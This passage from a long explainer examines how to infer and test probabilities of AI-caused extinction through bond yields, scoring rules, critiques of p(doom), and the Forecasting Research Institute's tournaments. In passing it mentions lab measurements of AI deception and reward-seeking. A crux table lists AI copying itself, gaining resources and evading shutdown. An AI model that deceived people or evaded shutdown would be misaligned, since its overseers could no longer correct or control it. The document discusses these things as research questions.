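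*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a larger version of the study published in July 2026, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. This version separates the 17 releases around which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier from the 13 around which it moved later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that pointed to faster progress. If investors had reacted to those releases with more hope of a boom or more fear of extinction, yields should have risen.

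It is hard to believe that better models made investors less afraid, because the implied fall in the probability of doom or bliss is so large. If changes in that probability explained the whole market reaction to the 30 releases, the releases together would have lowered the annual probability by 2.93 percentage points. Unless it rose again between releases, it must have started at 2.93% or more, and a steady 2.93% a year amounts to a 45% chance within twenty years. Chow and colleagues had inferred from the low interest rates of 2022 that investors thought such outcomes far less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also find the size of their estimates surprising and call some of their model's assumptions implausible.

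They also checked the explanation by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected bonds. Doom or bliss would make both kinds worthless, so a change in the probability of either outcome should not affect their relative price. For bonds of nine years or longer, the relative price did change around the releases, so something else must have contributed. Investors may have come to expect lower inflation.

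Other economists have suggested reasons why good news about AI might lower rates even if investors expect a boom:

- The gains may go to people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind, which Cowen's blog presented in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.
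- The gains may make rich people richer, and since they save a large share of what they get, there is more money to lend.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear change around the releases.

Maresca's result contradicts Chow and colleagues, who had argued that even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its reluctance to save would largely determine interest rates. Theory does not settle which way rates should move. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca found that they would rise substantially. In its model, households compete for wealth before the AI arrives because richer households will control more of its labor.

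The finding also depends on the choice of releases. Daniel Björkegren repeated the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields typically rose by roughly 0.10 points around those releases, and with both kinds included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 version by Andrews and Farboodi, the overall fall is statistically significant within 15 trading days either side of a release, but not within 30 days when they also allow for having tested many bonds at once. The falls around the 17 encouraging releases are more robust. Investors probably do respond to news about AI, but we can infer very little from their response about how likely they think extinction is.

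### Extinction or abundance

Even a dramatic rise in interest rates would not show whether investors expected catastrophe or rapid growth. Going by the table above, long-term real rates of 6.3% could mean that investors saw a 50% chance of extinction within twenty years, or that they saw no danger and expected growth of 5.3% a year instead of 1.8%. In the model by Chow and colleagues, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from zero to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The rate depends mainly on when investors expect such AI, so it resembles the milestone bets more than the extinction bets.

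The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the rule implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar would soon be worth little to people if growth only gave them more of what they already have. But if growth also brings new kinds of goods, rich people may still have plenty to spend that dollar on, so the prospect of a boom gives them less reason to stop saving.

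Share prices alone can't show whether investors expect an AI catastrophe. Chow and colleagues point out that a chipmaker's high share price can reflect only the futures in which its owners live to enjoy the profits. A boom might also lower share prices by raising interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today.

The comparison between the two kinds of bond suggests a better test, which is to compare the price of a future dividend with that of a bond that pays out in the same year. Faster growth should change this relative price by raising the dividends that investors expect from companies. A greater risk of extinction should lower both prices in the same proportion, because neither payment would be worth anything if everyone were dead. If interest rates rose sharply while these relative prices stayed the same, fear of extinction would therefore explain the rise much better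 than ordinary growth. However, prices would be exactly the same if investors had come to expect bliss instead.

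## Whether a probability of extinction can be tested

Bets and bond prices can show how likely people think extinction is, but not whether they are right. One way to find out is to wait and see if humanity survives. If it does, pessimists can correctly reply that they gave a probability, and that things with a 10% chance usually don't happen. This reply is much weaker for pessimists who said extinction was very likely.

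### What survival would show

Suppose a pessimist gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2050, and a rival gives 0%. The pessimist therefore gives a 90% chance that people will be alive in 2051, and the rival gives 100%. If people are alive then, the likelihood ratio of the pessimist's forecast to the rival's is 0.9, and a reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the pessimist 47% of the weight. If the pessimist had said 99% instead of 10%, that share would be about 1%.

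| Stated chance of extinction by the date | Likelihood ratio after survival, against a rival who said 0% | Credit the rival earns | Weight the pessimist keeps, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 bit | 49.7% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.15 bit | 47% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 1% |

Garfinkel, whose estimate is in the low to mid single digits, can fairly use the reply, but Yudkowsky could not if somebody built the kind of AI he warns about and people went on living alongside it. Survival would not strictly refute a 99% forecast, since one such forecast in a hundred should fail, but it would come about as close as a single event can. Someone who forecasts exactly 0% takes an even bigger risk, because extinction would refute that figure completely.

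A moderate forecast is easier to test if the forecaster makes it repeatedly. Someone who gives each new generation of AI a 10% chance of causing extinction should give humanity a 35% chance of surviving ten generations and about a 10% chance of surviving twenty-two. Nobody can score a single 10% forecast for the whole century until 2101.

A person can also remain nearly certain of doom after many safe years. The imagined borrower, for example, was sure that doom would come by 2050 but thought it equally likely to come in any year until then.

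### The case against using the numbers

A single outcome can barely distinguish a 10% probability of extinction from 0%, so readers need some other reason to trust a moderate figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no good reason exists. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. But they think governments owe an explanation to people whose freedom they restrict, and that a forecaster can supply one in only three ways.

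One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, but that is accurate enough to set premiums. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

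A forecaster might instead deduce the probability from a theory. Scientists have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain. Those estimates rest on much shakier assumptions, and they don't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

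That leaves personal judgment, which we might trust in someone with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters. F always knows and states the true probability of an event. G does the same, except that G never says less than 1%, and so greatly overstates very rare dangers. F and G answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. We would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would get the better logarithmic score.

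The number is so large because G's habit affects only one answer in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. If G's minimum is ε, the average difference between their scores is proportional to ε². Luck adds noise that shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting this difference takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 10⁸ when ε is 0.01.

The example requires a hundred million questions mostly because of how it is designed. If F and G answered the same questions, chance would affect their scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a habit of overstating rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". Their argument about reference classes is stronger than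 their argument about scoring, because those thousand questions would have to be about something like floods or bank failures, and a forecaster who is excellent at predicting floods may be no better than anyone else at forecasting AI.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, they set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger.

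Another of their reasons is that the logarithmic rule infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for something that then happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster will report the high end of a range. The rule distorts forecasts less than this suggests. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% will expect the best score from reporting the average, about 5%, which is also the right figure to act on.

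A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that nobody can say what would happen without human intervention. For an asteroid, we can work out the danger if people do nothing, then decide whether to deflect it, but AI doesn't exist unless people build it. Companies also try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so every p(doom) includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. If governments act and everyone lives, a pessimist who meant "50% unless governments act" loses no credit, while one who meant 50% with all responses included scores one bit worse than a rival who said 0%. People who quote these figures rarely say which they mean.

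### Numbers that the world can correct

The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and philosophy, makes a broader attack in *Not Even Wrong*. Its model of a good probability comes from John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure against the parish records, and would have found the mistake if he had doubled it. The institute argues that a p(doom) only has to be consistent with its holder's other beliefs, so if one person says 95% and another says 50%, no observation could settle who is right.

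That claim is too strong for those two figures. If the date passes and people are alive, the person who said 50% gave that outcome ten times the probability that the other person did, and scores 3.3 bits higher. The institute is much closer to the truth about small differences. It complains that a person can go from 5% to 7.5% just by switching to a different story about how AI kills us. If people survive, someone who stayed at 5% would score only 0.04 bits higher than someone who switched.

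The institute's better argument is that researchers can measure how often an AI deceives people in a laboratory, but have no tested model that turns this into a probability of extinction. During the covid pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists put data on hospital admissions into models and could compare the results with actual deaths. The institute wants AI researchers to make claims that can be proved wrong, such as that a certain kind of training will produce deception. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on reward-seeking test claims of this kind.

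The physicist David Deutsch objects more generally to forecasts that depend on future knowledge. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Anyone who could say in detail what researchers will discover in 2035 would already have discovered it. Whether AI kills us depends partly on future discoveries, including any that make powerful systems safe. A p(doom) for 2100 is therefore a prophecy in his sense, even when expressed as a percentage.

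Deutsch's objection applies equally to people who are sure that someone will solve the problem in time. It does not rule out every forecast that involves new knowledge. For decades, people correctly predicted better chips by extending the trend in computing power, without knowing how engineers would make them. But there is no comparable trend in how often civilizations survive superintelligent AI, so the objection is much stronger against p(doom) than against a forecast about chips.

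### Probabilities for events that happen once

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) first argues that such numbers are useful in conversation. If a team of experts tells a space agency that a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely", the agency can't tell whether they mean 5% or 25%, and its plans might differ between the two. A percentage removes the ambiguity, and giving one doesn't imply that anyone has run the experiment many times.

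Alexander uses three coins to answer the objection that a precise number suggests more knowledge than its author has. One is fair. Another is biased, but you don't know toward which side. The third might not be a coin, and someone has arbitrarily labeled its two possible results "heads" and "tails". You should give heads a 50% chance in each case, although you know far more about the fair coin than about the others. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that people can ask how much evidence is behind it if they want to know.

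*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes stating the risk as two numbers, to show how much is unknown. Its example is a die with a star on one side, and perhaps on three others that you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET calls the lower number "Belief" and the higher one "Plausibility". Two numbers are more informative than one when people know very little. But it is harder to hold people to a range, since someone who puts the risk between 1% and 90% will not look very wrong whatever happens.

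Alexander's strongest evidence is the record of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Suppose the team gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. If someone changed such forecasts to 20% or 83%, the forecasts would match events less well, and an oil trader who relied on the altered figures would lose money. Alexander thinks we may as well call the 17% a probability. For anyone who still objects, he offers the word "shmrobability" and says his own shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

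The Cosmos Institute answers that Samotsvety's 17% is useful because such forecasters also say 17% about hundreds of other things, and about 17% of those happen. The forecasters learn from quick results on similar questions. Extinction by AI offers neither quick results nor similar questions, so their record doesn't show that a 20% estimate for extinction is useful in the same way. Alexander has shown that people can give good probabilities for one-off events, which Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept, but he says less about whether anyone does so for extinction by AI.

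Scott Alexander argues that we are not completely ignorant about whether AI could destroy the world. Someone who knew nothing about the question should say 50%, he says, but most of us would go lower because we know that very few technologies threaten the world, though AI seems more likely to do so than a minor invention. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that answers his essay point by point, attacks the 50% figure. The figure depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Extinction gets 50% if the only other possibility is survival, but a third if we count survival under AI control and survival under human control separately. More evidence would make this choice matter less, but we have little evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

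A government that declines to estimate the probability of extinction still has to decide what to do. Suppose it could delay a new AI system at a cost of $500 billion, that the delay would halve the probability of extinction, p, and that officials value avoiding extinction at $100 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if 0.5 × p × $100 trillion is more than $500 billion, which means that p is above 1%. If the government allows the system without delay, it is acting as though p is below 1%. Officials don't have to decide whether p is 10% or 30%, since the delay is worth its cost in both cases.

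The critics reply that people routinely make decisions without such numbers. The Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. It recommends a mix of approaches, cheap and reversible steps, and clear milestones. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes continually criticizing the available options and choosing the one that best survives the criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

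These methods work well for choosing cheap precautions, but judging an expensive one still requires some view of how likely the danger is. Critics of the $500 billion delay would have to argue about that likelihood, even if they gave no percentages. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves reject restrictions on AI development as "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that the uncertainty applies to their claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

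Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that another reason to state probabilities is that they let us track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress and hold people accountable. Hickman also worked on the most ambitious attempt to do this for people who disagree about extinction.

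### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group before the two groups met. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament for its estimates of biological catastrophes, describes its prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030.

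No organizer can pay a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore gave bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). These bonuses reward people for understanding the debate, but a group can predict its own opinions perfectly and still be wrong about AI.

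The medians below are for events before 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

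With the invented costs above, the government should delay the system if it believes the AI experts and allow it if it believes the superforecasters. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Four months of discussion hardly changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

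Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted live calls instead of comment threads. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

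People who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. This may simply be because most participants gave low figures, so anyone with a low estimate who assumed that others agreed would predict their answers well. The pattern is therefore not necessarily a reason to trust the lower figures.

A survey of the public produced a more worrying result. When the institute asked for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, people's estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect one hundredth as large would still lower an estimate by a factor of 10,000, for example from 3% to 3 in a million.

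### Accuracy and estimates of extinction

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Readers could use them to check whether the more accurate forecasters were also more worried.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave 24.6%. If the four results were independent, together they would provide about six bits of evidence in favor of the experts over the superforecasters.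 The true figure is smaller, because the same unexpected progress in language models explains much of all four results.

Superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on some other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events.

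The institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The scores therefore don't support either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the worried experts' 3%. A test on 38 questions might miss a weak relationship, and most of the questions had little to do with AI. The tournament did provide the kind of accountability Hickman wants, but its results so far don't show whose estimates of extinction risk to believe.

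More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will by then say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts will score about 3.2 bits better than the superforecasters if he does, and about 0.12 bits worse if he doesn't.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

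In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower aim. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week study, which brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the study and recommended many of the worried participants. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31.

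The forecasters were to estimate the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy tiny for a million years. This definition is narrower than the catastrophe claim because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4, not because of anything a skeptic had said. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

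The participants also searched for "cruxes", events observable by 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the best ones, the participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it happened. Skeptics have been asking pessimists for forecasts of this kind since 2010. The table gives group medians.

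| Event by 2030 | Its probability (worried / skeptics) | Worried group's estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics' estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
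| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The row on mathematics shows that a person's view of AI progress may reveal little about their view of extinction. Skeptics thought the mathematical results in that row were twice as likely as the worried group did. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, so the skeptics will probably score slightly better on this question, depending on the study's exact terms. But neither group said the event would change its estimate of catastrophe much. The median participant in each group also thought that 4% economic growth would not change their estimate of the danger.

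The METR question is much more useful. If evaluators report such abilities by the end of 2030, the worried group will outscore the skeptics by about 4.6 bits, because it gave the finding a 25% chance and the skeptics gave it 1%. If they don't, the skeptics will outscore the worried group by 0.4 bit. The skeptics also said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theoretical arguments. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

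Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A confident skeptic must therefore expect to remain a skeptic, however good the question used to test the estimate. The estimate could still rise sharply if something happens that the skeptic thought very unlikely.

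Another reason is that the groups trusted different people. The most informative question for each group, among those that would be settled by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics said they would become more worried if superforecasters did, but not less worried if alignment researchers such as Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah halved their estimates of the risk. If each group waits for its own side to change first, good evidence may take a long time to have any effect.

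The groups also started from different precedents. Skeptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The worried participants pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. A commenter on the study saw the pessimists' failure to persuade people with such good forecasting records as a strong sign against the pessimists' arguments. That is less convincing because AI's progress between 2022 and 2025 surprised superforecasters so much.

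The two sides' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly close. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. If humanity survives into the 2050s, people should be able to tell by then which of those dates was badly wrong.
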